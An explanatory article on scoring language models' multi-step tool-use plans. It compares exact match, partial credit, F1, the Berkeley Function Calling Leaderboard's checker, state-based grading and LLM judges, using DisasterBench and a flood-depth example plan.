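# Scoring multi-step tool-use plans: exact match, partial credit, and why tool selection accuracy overstates plan correctness

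## What a tool-use plan contains and what a grader compares

A tool-use plan is an ordered list of the software tools that a language model proposes to run to complete a task, with the inputs for each one. A language model by itself produces only text, so to forecast rain or search a database, it has to write a request that another program carries out. Many tasks need several requests, with later ones using the results of earlier ones. To measure how well a model plans, researchers give it tasks for which they already have a correct plan, called the reference plan. A program called the grader then compares the model's plan with the reference plan. The score depends heavily on which parts of the plans the grader compares and how it turns the matches into a number.

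### Tools, calls, parameters and dependencies

A tool is a program, such as a weather model, image classifier or search engine, with a fixed interface. The interface consists of a name, a description, a list of the inputs the tool needs and a list of the outputs it returns. A call is one use of a tool. To write a call, the model has to give the tool's name and a value for each input. An input's name and value together form a parameter, also called an argument. For example, a call that runs an image classifier on a photograph might have a parameter with the name `image` and the value `16611.jpg`.

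Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *m&m's*, a benchmark of tasks with images, text and audio, write a plan as a sequence of calls,

t₁(a = v, …), t₂(a = v, …), …, tₘ(a = v, …)

where each t is a tool, each a the name of one of its parameters and each v the value. One of their tasks starts from a photograph of a piece of clothing that the user wants to know more about. The plan first classifies the image, which yields the word "kimono", and then searches Wikipedia for that word. Nobody who writes the plan in advance can know the word, so the search call holds a placeholder instead: the number of the earlier step and the name of the output to take from it. Such a link is a dependency.

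A plan written as a list puts every call in order, even when some calls don't depend on each other. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The plan has four calls. One looks up Google, two in a row lead from Instagram to its parent company, and the last compares the results. The second Instagram call has to wait for the first, but the Google call can come before, between or after them without changing the answer, so its position relative to them carries no information.

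### Plans and trajectories

A plan in the strict sense is complete before any tool runs. Otani and colleagues call this full-horizon planning, in which the model sees only the user's question and writes every call. Alternatively, the model can write one call, run it and read the result before writing the next. The resulting record of calls and results is a trajectory. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from several language models, uses the terms "proactive" and "progressive" for these two approaches.

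The distinction matters for grading because a trajectory mixes the model's decisions with the behaviour of the tools. If a search returns nothing, a sensible agent searches again, which adds a step that no reference plan contains. A call can also fail when the model has made no mistake. *GeoDisaster* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse disasters from geographic data, therefore instructs its judge not to record an argument error when a server timed out on a call with the correct tool and arguments. Ma and colleagues point out that with older benchmarks that lacked reference plans, one can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad plan or a broken tool. Grading a written plan without running it avoids this ambiguity, but it also gives the model no chance to notice a mistake and recover.

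An agent can also take a mixed approach, writing a full plan, running it, and writing a new one only if a call fails. On questions over databases and Wikipedia, Otani and colleagues found this about as accurate as deciding one call at a time, with two to three times fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). They limit the finding to well-defined tasks and say the step-by-step method may still be better for exploratory work. It is therefore realistic to grade plans written in advance, at least for well-defined tasks.

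### The running example: a plan for flood depth

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for disaster response, is the example used in everything that follows. It has 26 tools, including flood models, damage detectors for satellite images and crowd counters, and 233 tasks that take between one and nine steps. To make each task, the researchers first drew a valid chain of tools as the reference plan, then had the language model GPT-4o write a request that the chain would satisfy, without naming any tool. Experts reviewed each pair in two rounds. A model under test gets the request and the specifications of all 26 tools, and must return a plan in JSON, a text format for structured data. No tools run, so even when the prompt asks for alternating "thoughts", "actions" and "observations", the model writes the observations itself. The grader compares only the final plan with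 the reference.

Suppose a user has a file of radar images of a storm and wants to know how deep the water will stand in the streets. Three of the tools, in this order, give the answer:

| Step | Tool | Inputs | Outputs | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `Precipitation_Nowcasting` | `radar_file` = "storm.h5" | `rain_forecast` | none |
| 1 | `precipitation_data_convert_tool` | `rain_data` = `rain_forecast` from step 0 | `converted_rain` | step 0 |
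| 2 | `Flood_depth_prediction` | `rainfall` = `converted_rain` from step 1 | `flood_depth` | step 1 |

The tool names and their order come from DisasterBench, while the file, input and output names are invented and simplified. Step 0 forecasts short-term rainfall, step 1 converts the forecast into input for the flood model, and step 2 predicts the water depth. The actual format has a sixth field for the outputs that a step takes from its predecessor, which the table includes in the dependency column.

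The link between steps 1 and 2 appears twice in the table, in the input of step 2 and in its dependency column. The two entries can contradict each other, and graders handle this differently. The definitions in *DisasterBench* compare both entries with the reference plan. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same benchmark, discards the model's dependency entries and rebuilds them from the inputs before grading, so a wrong dependency entry doesn't affect the grade if the inputs are correct. This mistake cannot occur in formats such as that of *m&m's*, which record links only in the parameters.

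### Four faulty versions

Four altered copies of this plan will serve to compare the grading rules.

1. The misrouted plan has the right tools in the right order, but the input of step 2 names `rain_forecast` from step 0 instead of `converted_rain` from step 1. Its dependency column still reads "step 1".
2. The mislabelled plan has the right tools and the right inputs. Only the dependency column of step 2 is wrong: it reads "step 0".
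3. The wrong-tool plan has `depth_speed_model`, which estimates traffic speed from the depth of water on the road, at step 2 in place of the flood-depth tool. Its input `water_depth` takes `converted_rain` from step 1, its output is `traffic_speed`, and the dependency column still reads "step 1".
4. The padded plan repeats all three steps of the reference plan exactly and then adds a step 3, which runs `depth_speed_model` on `flood_depth`, although the user asked only about the water.

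A model that misroutes an input will often make a matching error in the dependency column. The example separates the two mistakes to show how each affects a score. Misrouting is fairly common in real output. In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues describe plans that pass a map of segmented objects to a landslide detector that should have received the original image.

These plans would cause different amounts of damage if they were run. The misrouted plan gives the flood model unconverted data, so the model either crashes or, worse, returns a wrong number. The wrong-tool plan answers a different question from the one the user asked. The mislabelled plan may well work if the software running it orders steps by their inputs, but software that schedules steps by the dependency column could start step 2 too early. The padded plan returns the right flood depth but makes one unnecessary call.

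Whether the padded plan counts as faulty is a matter of convention. DisasterBench's prompt requires the model to choose the minimum set of tools, so the extra step is an error there. The rubric of *GeoFaham* (2026), a system of cooperating agents for disaster maps and statistics, does not penalise additional useful steps unless they bring harmful redundancy or unsupported operations. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, reports a list of seven tool-call errors from an earlier benchmark, ToolScan. The list includes redundant calls, wrong parameter names, wrong values and invented tools, but not wrong dependency entries.

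Before comparing a plan with a reference, the follow-up study checks that the text parses, every tool exists, every required input is present, and every placeholder points to a real output of an earlier step. All four plans would pass, as did 42,127 of the 45,246 plans (93%) that Chen and colleagues checked. The checks ignore the values and types of inputs, so a plan that gives a flood model the wrong rainfall data can still pass. Judging whether a well-formed plan is also a good one requires the reference plan or some other source of truth about the task.

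### Two meanings of partial credit

The strictest comparison is exact match, which gives a plan 1 if every graded field of every step agrees with the reference plan and 0 otherwise. Any less strict comparison is called partial credit, a term that covers two quite different ideas.

One method is partial credit, in which the grader judges each step separately and reports the fraction that are correct. A four-step plan with one wrong step scores 0.75.

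The other is credit for some aspects, where the grader checks whether the plan gets one property, such as the choice of tools, right at every step. A plan can then earn full credit for its tools and none for its parameters. Each aspect is still scored all or nothing, so a single wrong tool in a nine-step plan loses all the credit for tools.

*GeoDisaster* scores tool choice both at the current step and over the whole trajectory. `Tool` measures the choice at the current step. `AnyOr` covers the whole trajectory and is 1 only if every expected tool appears as many times as the task requires, in any order. `SameO` also requires the right order. Any of these three scores could be called "tool correctness". A separate score, `ArgN`, covers the names of the required arguments.

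How many fields count and how many steps must be right are independent choices, so they combine:

| | Every step must be right | Each step earns its own credit |
|---|---|---|
| All fields count | exact match | share of steps right in every field |
| Only the tools count | Tool Accuracy | share of steps with the right tool |

DisasterBench defines Tool Accuracy (capitalized) as the share of tasks in which the whole sequence of tools is correct, and it has matching scores for parameters and dependencies. People often call the metric in the cell to its right "tool accuracy" too, in speech and sometimes in papers, and that metric can be far higher on the same plans.

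### Averaging over steps and over tasks

A grader can combine results across a benchmark's tasks in several valid ways, which can give different scores for the same plans. For example, a model might get the only step of one task right and three of the four steps of another. Pooling the steps gives 4 of 5 correct, or 80%. Averaging each task's share of correct steps gives (100% + 75%) / 2 = 87.5%. Counting only wholly correct plans gives 1 of 2, or 50%.

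Pooling over steps also shifts weight towards long plans. In DisasterBench, 35 of the 233 tasks (15%) need a single step. Tasks average 2.53 steps across the benchmark, so these 35 account for only about 6% of all steps. Single-step tasks tend to be easy, so an average over tasks gives easy tasks more weight than a pooled average does.

In the follow-up study, Chen and colleagues had models write many plans per task and selected the plan that appeared most often. In 265 cases, a wrong plan beat a correct one. Among these winning plans, an average of 61% of the tool positions matched the reference plan, but only 27.5% of the plans had the whole tool sequence right. Because this group includes only wrong plans, neither figure measures how good the models are in general. The figures differ only because one counts individual positions and the other counts whole sequences.

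### Precision, recall and F1

Step-by-step credit needs a rule for pairing steps, since an extra call near the start of a plan shifts every later step out of position. A popular workaround is to ignore positions and compare collections of items, usually tool names.

Precision and recall describe such a comparison. Precision is the share of items in the predicted plan that also appear in the reference plan, so it falls when the model adds items that don't belong. Recall is the share of items in the reference plan that also appear in the predicted plan, so it falls when the model leaves items out. If the reference plan uses five different tools and the model names four, three of them correctly, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5.

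Either fraction alone is easy to game. A model that names all the tools it knows has perfect recall, and one that names a single safe tool can have perfect precision. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the example, this gives 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. If a plan needs five tools and a model names only one of them, with no incorrect tools, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.2. The ordinary average of these is 0.6, but F1 is 0.33.

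Ma and colleagues apply this formula to tool names and call the result tool-F1, with a companion score, argname-F1, for parameter names. Because tool-F1 compares sets, a tool that the plan needs twice counts once, and the order of the calls does not affect the score. Parameter values and the links between steps do not affect it either.

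## Exact match: every step right or no credit

Exact match counts everything that tool-F1 leaves out. In DisasterBench, Chen and colleagues define it as

EM(P̂, P) = 1 if T̂ = T and ŝₜ = sₜ for every step t; otherwise 0

where P is the reference plan, T its number of steps and sₜ the step at position t. The hats mark the same things in the model's plan. Two steps are equal only if all six fields agree: number, tool, inputs, outputs, dependency, and the outputs taken from the earlier step. A model's score is the share of the 233 tasks with an EM of 1. The highest score in the DisasterBench results, 73.39% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, stands for 171 correct plans.

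All four faulty versions of the flood plan score 0. The padded plan has four steps against the reference plan's three, so it fails on length. The other three have the right length but fail at step 2: the misrouted plan on its inputs, the mislabelled plan on its dependency, and the wrong-tool plan on its tool, inputs and outputs. The misrouted plan has 17 of 18 fields right but gets the same score as an empty reply.

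### Two choices that make a score strict

A score's strictness depends partly on how the grader compares individual fields, which people often don't specify. Suppose the reference plan contains the date "April 1, 2024" and the model writes "April 1 2024". A grader that requires identical text rejects the model's version because the comma is missing. A more lenient grader cleans up both values and checks the result against a list of allowed answers. A human or a language model could instead judge the meaning, and would probably also accept "the first of April 2024".

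The other choice is how the grader combines the fields and steps into one number. It can demand that all of them be right, or it can take an average. The two choices are independent:

| How the grader compares a field | All must be right | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Identical value | exact match in DisasterBench | tool-F1 in *m&m's* |
| Cleaned-up value against a list of allowed answers | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | share of calls that pass the same check |
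| Judged meaning | plan passes if the judge approves every step | mean of the judge's marks |

Strict field comparison lowers scores more under exact match than under field averaging, because one wrongly rejected field fails the whole plan. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct fields, independently, over trivial format differences. A perfect three-step plan with 18 fields loses an average of 2 points under field averaging, but it passes exact match only 0.98¹⁸ of the time, or about 70%.

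### How the Berkeley leaderboard matches calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) compares calls leniently but combines the results strictly. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, describe it as widely adopted for single-turn requests. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, report that its matching method scales easily to thousands of functions. The grader compares the structure of the written calls, so it never has to run the functions.

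V4, the current version of Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to the official software page. The older tests of single calls remain but no longer dominate the total score. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists the model GLM-4.6 at 87.56% on one group of parsed-call tests, 55.70% on memory and 72.38% overall.

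Meta added a copy of the V3 checker to Llama Stack, its open-source toolkit, in March 2025. The code contains the full matching rule, though V4 may differ in details. In one item reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, the user wants to know the chance of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that shows a six 60% of the time. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The item comes from a part of the benchmark that runs the call, but it can also illustrate the parsed-call rule.

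1. **Parse the text.** The checker turns the model's output into a syntax tree, a structured form of the code, and extracts the function's name and its named arguments. Spacing, line breaks and the order of the arguments stop mattering. The checker also works out simple arithmetic, so `p=3/5` counts as 0.6. It drops arguments without names, however, so `calc_binomial_probability(20, 5, 0.6)` fails at step 4.
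2. **Count the calls.** If the number differs from the reference, the answer is wrong.
3. **Compare the function's name.** It has to match character for character.
4. **Check which parameters are present.** Every required parameter must be there. Any other parameter must appear both in the function's description and in the reference answer.
5. **Check the types.** The checker accepts a whole number where the function expects a decimal, but not the reverse, so `n=20.0` fails. So does `p="0.6"`, which is text.
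6. **Compare the values.** The reference answer holds a list of allowed values for each parameter, and the model's value must be on it. Before comparing text, the checker converts it to lower case and removes spaces and the characters , . / - _ * and ^. Numbers get no such leeway: 0.61 is wrong if the list contains only 0.6.
7. **Check what the model left out.** It may omit an optional parameter only if the reference answer marks it as one that can be missing.

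A failure at any point gives the whole answer 0.

According to a comment in the code, the checker cleans up text so that it doesn't reject a date over a missing comma. This can also hide real errors. The dates "2024-1-11" and "2024-11-1" both become "2024111", so the checker would accept 1 November for 11 January. The lists of allowed values have the opposite weakness, because the checker rejects any valid wording their makers didn't think of.

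Some requests need several calls at once, such as the weather in three cities. For these, the checker ignores order, which suits calls that don't depend on each other. It takes each reference call in turn and looks for an unused call in the model's answer that passes steps 3 to 7. If it can't find one for every reference call, the answer scores 0. Because the checker never revisits a pairing, it can reject a correct set of calls. This happens when two of the model's calls match the first reference call and the checker pairs it with the only one that also matches the second.

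Under this rule, the misrouted, wrong-tool and padded versions of the flood plan would still score 0. The mislabelled plan would pass, because BFCL's calls have no dependency column. But a rule that ignores order suits such a plan poorly, since it would also accept the three calls in reverse. Chen and colleagues fix the order in DisasterBench because later steps use the outputs of particular earlier ones.

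### Small conventions that change scores

A grader needs rules for differences in notation before it can compare plans. These rules tend to appear in papers' appendices, but under exact match any one of them can determine whether a plan gets credit.

- **Lists.** DisasterBench sorts each step's list of dependencies, so [0, 1] equals [1, 0]. This seldom matters, because the prompt allows each step at most one dependency. The grader also treats −1, the code for "no dependency", as equal to [−1], a difference that models are more likely to produce.
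- **Empty values.** In DisasterBench, a step that takes nothing from earlier steps has the value null in its last field. Two nulls count as equal. The definition doesn't extend this to an empty list, so a model that writes one in place of null could lose the whole plan.
- **Output that doesn't parse.** DisasterBench counts it as wrong and makes no attempt at repair. The rule has little effect there, since format errors make up at most 0.2% of failures under any prompting method. BFCL also counts such output as wrong, except in tests where none of the available functions fits the request. The right answer is then to make no call, and the checker in Llama Stack gives full credit to any text that it can't parse as one. A polite refusal passes, and so does a garbled call.
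- **Names.** Some companies' interfaces forbid dots in function names, so a model has to write `math_factorial` for `math.factorial`. An early draft of Meta's copy made the same change to the reference name for a list of affected models. Yang (2025), in *factor in diff review comments*, deleted that code. Unless another part of the software makes up for it, those models fail on names that they had no means of writing correctly.
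- **Step numbers.** DisasterBench numbers steps from 0 and grades the number. If a model numbers the flood plan 1, 2, 3 and adjusts its links to match, the plan is just as good and scores 0. It also gets no credit for its tools, because Tool Accuracy checks step numbers too.

Step numbers may explain an odd result in DisasterBench. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57.94% when it wrote the plan directly, but only 36.05% when the prompt asked it to reason first. Chen and colleagues reran the reasoning-first test once with a setting that forces the model to produce valid JSON, and the score rose to 62.23%. They conclude that free reasoning interfered with the required format. They also record a "parameter error" as the first mistake in 48.9% of the tasks (114 plans).

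That category includes wrong step numbers as well as wrong inputs. If inputs had been the main problem, most of these plans would still have passed on Tool Accuracy, which ignores inputs. But only 12 plans in the whole run passed on Tool Accuracy and failed exact match, so at least 102 of the 114 failed both. Wrong or missing step numbers would produce this pattern, but so would a wrong input early in a plan and a wrong tool later, and the published totals don't show which happened. If numbering is the cause, much of the 26-point swing comes from a convention and is weak evidence about planning.

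### The case for strictness

The main argument for exact match is that errors carry over from one tool to the next. Chen and colleagues point out that a single wrong input or link can give later tools the wrong intermediate result. If the misrouted flood plan returns a wrong water depth, getting the other 17 fields right doesn't help the user. The argument is weaker for the mislabelled and padded plans, which can still produce the right depth. It also holds only if the reference plan is the only good one, and some tasks have valid alternatives.

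Exact match is also very hard to pass by luck. If a program picks each tool at random from the 26 in DisasterBench, its chance of getting a sequence of L tools right is 26⁻ᴸ. For the average length of 2.53 steps, that is about 2.6 in 10,000. The average chance over the whole benchmark is higher, because short plans are much easier to guess. The program has a 1 in 26 chance on each of the 35 single-step tasks, so it should get one or two of them right. Those tasks alone bring the average over all 233 to about 58 in 10,000. These figures cover only the choice of tools, and a correct plan also needs the right inputs and outputs.

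Looser scores can be much easier to earn without any planning. Chen and colleagues tested simple programs that contain no language model:

| Program | Tool Accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Picks tools whose descriptions share words with the request | 5.58% | 0% |
| Knows the first tool, the last tool and the number of steps | 51.07% | 0% |
| Knows the whole tool sequence, fills in parameters at random | 100% | 0% |

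The zero in the last row is expected, since random values almost never match. In the middle row, a program that never reads the request but is given the plan's start and end gets the whole tool sequence right in half the tasks. That is a higher Tool Accuracy than any of the three small Ministral models reached when they wrote their plans directly. The comparison is unfair because the models had no such hints, but it shows how few sequences are possible once both ends are fixed.

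Exact match also takes little compute, and two people who run the same grader on the same plans get the same score. That isn't guaranteed when a language model judges meaning.

### How much chance remains in a score

A repeatable grader still leaves the luck of which tasks the benchmark contains. Each task under exact match is a yes-or-no outcome, like a coin toss. If a model would solve a share p of all tasks of this kind, its score on n of them has a standard error, the typical size of the random deviation, of

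√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.70 and n = 233, the standard error is √(0.21 / 233) = 0.030, or 3 percentage points. An observed score of 70% is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 64% to 76%, the usual 95% range of two standard errors either way. The formula treats the tasks as independent, but DisasterBench tasks share 26 tools and one map of permitted connections, and some single-step tasks are variants of each other. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger.

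Many gaps in the DisasterBench results are smaller than this. Gemini's best score, 73.39%, came from a method that searches over several candidate plans. With plain written reasoning it scored 72.53%, a difference of two tasks. The best scores of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, 65.67% and 66.52%, are also two tasks apart. These gaps are too small to justify preferring either method or either model. The 36-point gap between Gemini's best score and that of the smallest model, Ministral-3B, is far too large to be due to chance.

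For gaps in between, it matters whether the models attempt the same tasks. Suppose one model solves 163 tasks (70%) and another 151 (65%). If these came from two separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 4.3 points, so a 5-point lead would mean little. If the tasks are shared, only the tasks that exactly one model solves help show which is better. A 16 to 4 split of 20 such tasks is convincing, but a 46 to 34 split of 80 could easily be chance. Both splits fit the same two percentages, so a benchmark that publishes results task by task supports much firmer comparisons.

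Chen and colleagues ran each combination of model and method once. They argue that the differences between methods, often more than 5 points, are generally large enough to hold up despite variation between runs. But a ranking that holds up across repeated runs on these 233 tasks could still change on 233 new ones. Picking each model's best result out of five methods adds a further bias, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. A benchmark would need 2,100 tasks, nine times as many as DisasterBench has, to bring the standard error down to 1 point for a model that scores 70%.

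## Correct plans that exact match rejects, and ways to accept them

Exact match falsely rejects a plan that departs from the reference plan in a harmless way and would have completed the task. Adding tasks makes the score less noisy but doesn't correct these false rejections. Repeated runs won't reveal them, because the grader rejects the same plan every time. False rejections can also change a ranking if one model departs from the reference plans more often than another.

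### Where false rejections come from

Some steps can run in any order. In the plan that compares Google with Instagram's parent company, the Google lookup can come first, second or third, but a reference plan records only one of these orders. Five independent calls can run in 120 orders. A plan with some dependencies needs a rule for which orders are allowed.

Two tools can also do the same job. One plan in *m&m's* classifies an image and then generates a text from the result. Ma and colleagues list three other tools that could replace the classifier: an image captioner, an object detector and a tool that answers questions about images. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, gave 106 tasks extra tools that do the work of two or three steps at a lower total cost, and asked models for the cheapest correct plan. The original reference plans use the separate steps, so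 exact match against them would reject the cheapest correct plans.

Optional parameters cause smaller differences. Suppose the flood-depth tool has an optional parameter `unit` that defaults to "metres". A plan that writes out `unit = "metres"` scores 0 under exact match, even though it gives the same result as a reference plan that leaves `unit` out. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a test of language models as graders, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) use a scoring program that gives a call half credit for its parameters if it has all the expected names plus some extra ones.

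Finally, the reference plan may be wrong. For *m&m's*, a program generated 4,427 pairs of requests and plans, and three annotators judged whether each plan fully solved its request. Any two annotators agreed on about 76% of the pairs on average, and all three approved only 1,565 (35%). Ma and colleagues then removed 349 of those because the tools gave poor results when they ran, such as an empty answer partway through. Without these checks, the benchmark would have kept many reference plans that at least one annotator thought inadequate.

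A mistake in the reference solution does the most damage when a benchmark accepts only one answer. Google's NATURAL PLAN, which covers trips, meetings and calendars, has a single solution for each task, according to *Benchmarks for Agentic Behaviors*. If that solution is wrong, every right answer fails. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on NATURAL PLAN, using GPT-5-mini to compare each answer with the recorded solution. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3% on meetings but only 5.3% on trips, while Gemini-3-flash scored 98.4% on trips. Since Gemini-3-flash matched nearly all the trip solutions, errors in those solutions are unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's low score. The more likely cause is GPT-5.4's plans or the way the judge read them, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

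### How often it happens

In 2024, Ma and colleagues measured the effect of accepting equivalent tools by adding alternative plans to their references. They searched for tools with the same input and output types as the original, asked GPT-4 for tools with the same function, and checked the candidates by hand. They then combined the approved tools for each position to form the alternative plans. With these plans added, the share of plans with an acceptable tool sequence rose by 0 to 4.65 percentage points, depending on the model and the set-up. When GPT-4 wrote its whole plan at once, the share rose from 70.63% to 72.44%.

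A gain of under 5 points is small as a share of all the tasks in the benchmark but larger as a share of the plans that deserved credit. In one set-up, Gemini-pro's score rose from 40.70% to 45.35%, so scoring against a single reference plan had rejected about one in ten of its acceptable tool sequences. For GPT-4, it had rejected about one in forty.

Differences in wording cause far more correct plans to be rejected. Many of these tasks need free text, such as a prompt for an image generator, which can be written in many ways. About 71% of GPT-4's plans had the right tools and parameter names, but only about 15% also had values identical to the reference plan's. When Ma and colleagues accepted any text that logically implied the reference text, the share rose to more than 40%. By that standard, exact comparison had rejected over 60% of the good plans. But the looser rule can also accept wrong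 plans. "A shark wearing a hat" implies "a shark", so a plan that added an unwanted hat would pass.

The *Agent Planning Benchmark* covers longer plans. Of its 4,209 tasks from 22 fields, 1,109 ask for a complete plan, and these plans average about 12 steps. Sun and colleagues had people grade 720 answers from 12 models. In a group of 267 correct answers, the graders marked 54 (20%) as "correct but different", meaning they reached the goal by a different route from the reference.

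This 20% is not the benchmark's false rejection rate. The published figures on judges' performance on the 720 answers imply that people accepted 413 of them, so the 267 are only some of the accepted answers and may not be typical. The true rate under exact match could also be higher, because an answer can follow the reference route but word it differently. The benchmark rules out exact match for complete plans, because its prompt asks models to describe in words any value that comes from an earlier step, and correct plans can describe the same value differently.

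### How tightly the task fixes the plan

Exact match tends to reject more correct plans when a task leaves more choices to the model. If a user asks for a children's picture of a shark, the model can choose how to word the prompt and perhaps which tool to use. If a user asks for a probability computed from three given numbers and only one function is available, the model has almost nothing to choose. The false rejection rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

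Chen and colleagues defend exact match on the ground that each DisasterBench request has exactly one matching plan. Their experts revised or discarded ambiguous tasks. The map of permitted connections also limits the alternatives, since it includes 81 of the 650 possible links between 26 different tools, or about one in eight.

The defence is convincing on step order for most tasks. Single-step tasks have no order, and another 166 tasks are chains of successive steps. The remaining 32 tasks (14%) have branches, in which one output goes to several later steps. If two branches don't feed each other and the request doesn't say which comes first, either order works. Swapping them changes the step numbers and the tool at each position, so a correct plan would fail both exact match and Tool Accuracy. Reordering can cause false rejections in at most these 32 tasks.

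Equivalent tools are harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues chose tools that overlap in function, such as one anomaly detector for forests and another for cities, to test whether models notice the differences. This overlap also makes it more likely that a second plan would work. The reviewers checked that each reference plan suits its request and respects the permitted connections, but other good plans could pass the same checks. Experts could estimate how many rejected plans deserve credit by judging a sample of them without seeing the reference plans.

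### Lists and graphs of accepted plans

The simplest remedy is to store several reference plans per task and accept a match with any of them. Grading still takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but the list of plans is hard to complete. A task with five independent calls, and two suitable tools for each call, has 120 × 2⁵ = 3,840 correct plans. The alternatives in *m&m's* replace tools position by position, so they don't cover plans that put the steps in another order.

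A list can also contain plans that don't work. Ma and colleagues checked by hand that one tool can replace another, which is easier than checking every resulting plan against every request. An image captioner can replace a classifier if the next step writes a story about the photograph. But in the kimono task, the next step searches Wikipedia, and a caption such as "a woman in a long robe" wouldn't find the right article.

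A more compact solution is to store only the steps a plan needs and which of them must come before others. The graph for the Google question has four steps and three links, one from the first Instagram call to the second and one from each company's last lookup to the comparison. It covers all three correct orders.

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs automatically. A language model drafts several plans from the task and the tool descriptions, without seeing a reference plan. A program discards drafts that name unknown tools, contain circular links or use outputs that don't exist. It keeps a step, called a milestone, if more than half of the remaining drafts include it, and it chooses the links in a similar way. When an agent later works on the task, an action can count towards a milestone only after the agent has reached every milestone that must come before it.

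The vote puts a mistake in the graph if most drafts share it. It can also leave out a necessary step if the drafts achieve that step with different tools and no version gets a majority. Shi and colleagues compared their graphs with ones that experts had made for the benchmark ToolSandbox and judged them valid. Their main result is that the method separates models more clearly than a single grade for the whole run. On ToolSandbox, their measure of separation rose from 0.027 to 0.050, though greater separation doesn't necessarily mean the grades are more accurate.

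### Comparing results instead of plans

Researchers who test models on writing database queries faced the same problem earlier. A common strict rule in that field, exact-set match, splits a SQL query into its clauses and compares the parts of each clause as sets. Suppose the question is which city has the most people. The reference query sorts the cities by population and takes the first, while the model's query selects the city whose population equals the maximum. Both find the right city, but their clauses differ, so exact-set match rejects the model's query.

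Execution match runs both queries and compares their results, so it accepts this answer. It also accepts some wrong answers. If the question asks for cities with more than a million people, a query for cities with at least a million returns the same list unless some city has exactly a million. Graders can catch more of these errors, but not all of them, by running both queries on several databases with different contents.

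State-based scoring applies this idea to tools that change their environment. The grader ignores the calls and checks the state they leave the environment in. *Benchmarks for Agentic Behaviors* describes an early example, WorkBench, by Styles, Miller and colleagues. WorkBench has 690 problems, which involve 26 tools and five simulated workplace databases, including email and a calendar. The grader checks whether the databases have changed as expected after the last call, so a model can use the tools in any order and recover from a poor first choice. τ-bench tests agents on conversations with simulated users, and its successor, τ²-bench, also has outcome-based success criteria.

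Comparing final states misses steps that only read information. The flood plan changes no database, so a grader that checked only the final state would pass the correct plan, all four faulty versions and a model that made no calls. The Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tests therefore check the results that calls return as well as the final state.

A bad plan can also produce the correct end state. Suppose a user asks for a meeting on Friday if the manager is free. A model that books the meeting without looking at the calendar passes an end-state check whenever the manager is free. A model that deletes a customer's records and then restores them can also pass such a check. ToolSandbox catches some of these plans with milestones, which an agent must reach, and "minefields", which it must avoid. These catch only the bad plans that the benchmark's designers anticipated.

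A grader that compares states still needs a rule for which texts count as equal. For example, the expected calendar entry might have the title "Budget review" while the model writes "Review of the budget".

In classical planning, a program can check a plan without a reference plan and without running anything. Planners use PDDL, a formal language, to describe what each action requires and what it changes. A validator goes through the plan action by action and checks whether it reaches the goal, so every valid order passes. However, the validator can approve a plan for the wrong task if the description doesn't match the user's request. This can happen in the system of La Malfa and colleagues, where a language model writes the description. They therefore need a further check against the original task, and they warn that language models are brittle judges when both plans are in ordinary language.

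### Language models as judges

A language model can, in principle, recognise any good plan, even one nobody anticipated. Sun and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro as their main judge. They give it the reference plan as one valid solution and tell it to check whether the model's plan would solve the task, not whether the two plans are similar. A different route counts as a logic error only if the plan has a real defect, such as a step that needs data no earlier step has produced.

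Sun and colleagues compared several judges with the human grades on the 720 answers. Their published precision, recall and agreement determine how many errors of each kind a judge made:

| Judge | Correct answers rejected (of 413) | Wrong answers accepted (of 307) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 (3%) | 44 (14%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro without the reference | 42 (10%) | 96 (31%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33 (8%) | 42 (14%) |
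| GPT-5 | 54 (13%) | 28 (9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 (10%) | 114 (37%) |

Even the best judge accepted one in seven wrong answers. Exact match would accept none of them if the reference plans are right. The reference also cut both kinds of error by more than half for Gemini 3 Pro.

A judge that sees the reference might still be biased against other routes. Gemini 3 Pro rejected 4 of the 54 "correct but different" answers (7%) and 4 of the 213 that followed the reference (2%). This is consistent with such a bias, but four rejections in each group are too few to establish it. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, rejecting 2 of the 54 (4%) and 21 of the 213 (10%).

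Lenient judging can also make models look more alike, because weak models have more wrong answers for a judge to accept. People passed 31.7% of the answers from the weakest model, InternVL3.5-30B, and 86.7% of those from GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge, passed 40.0% and 85.0%, reducing the gap between the two models from 55 points to 45.

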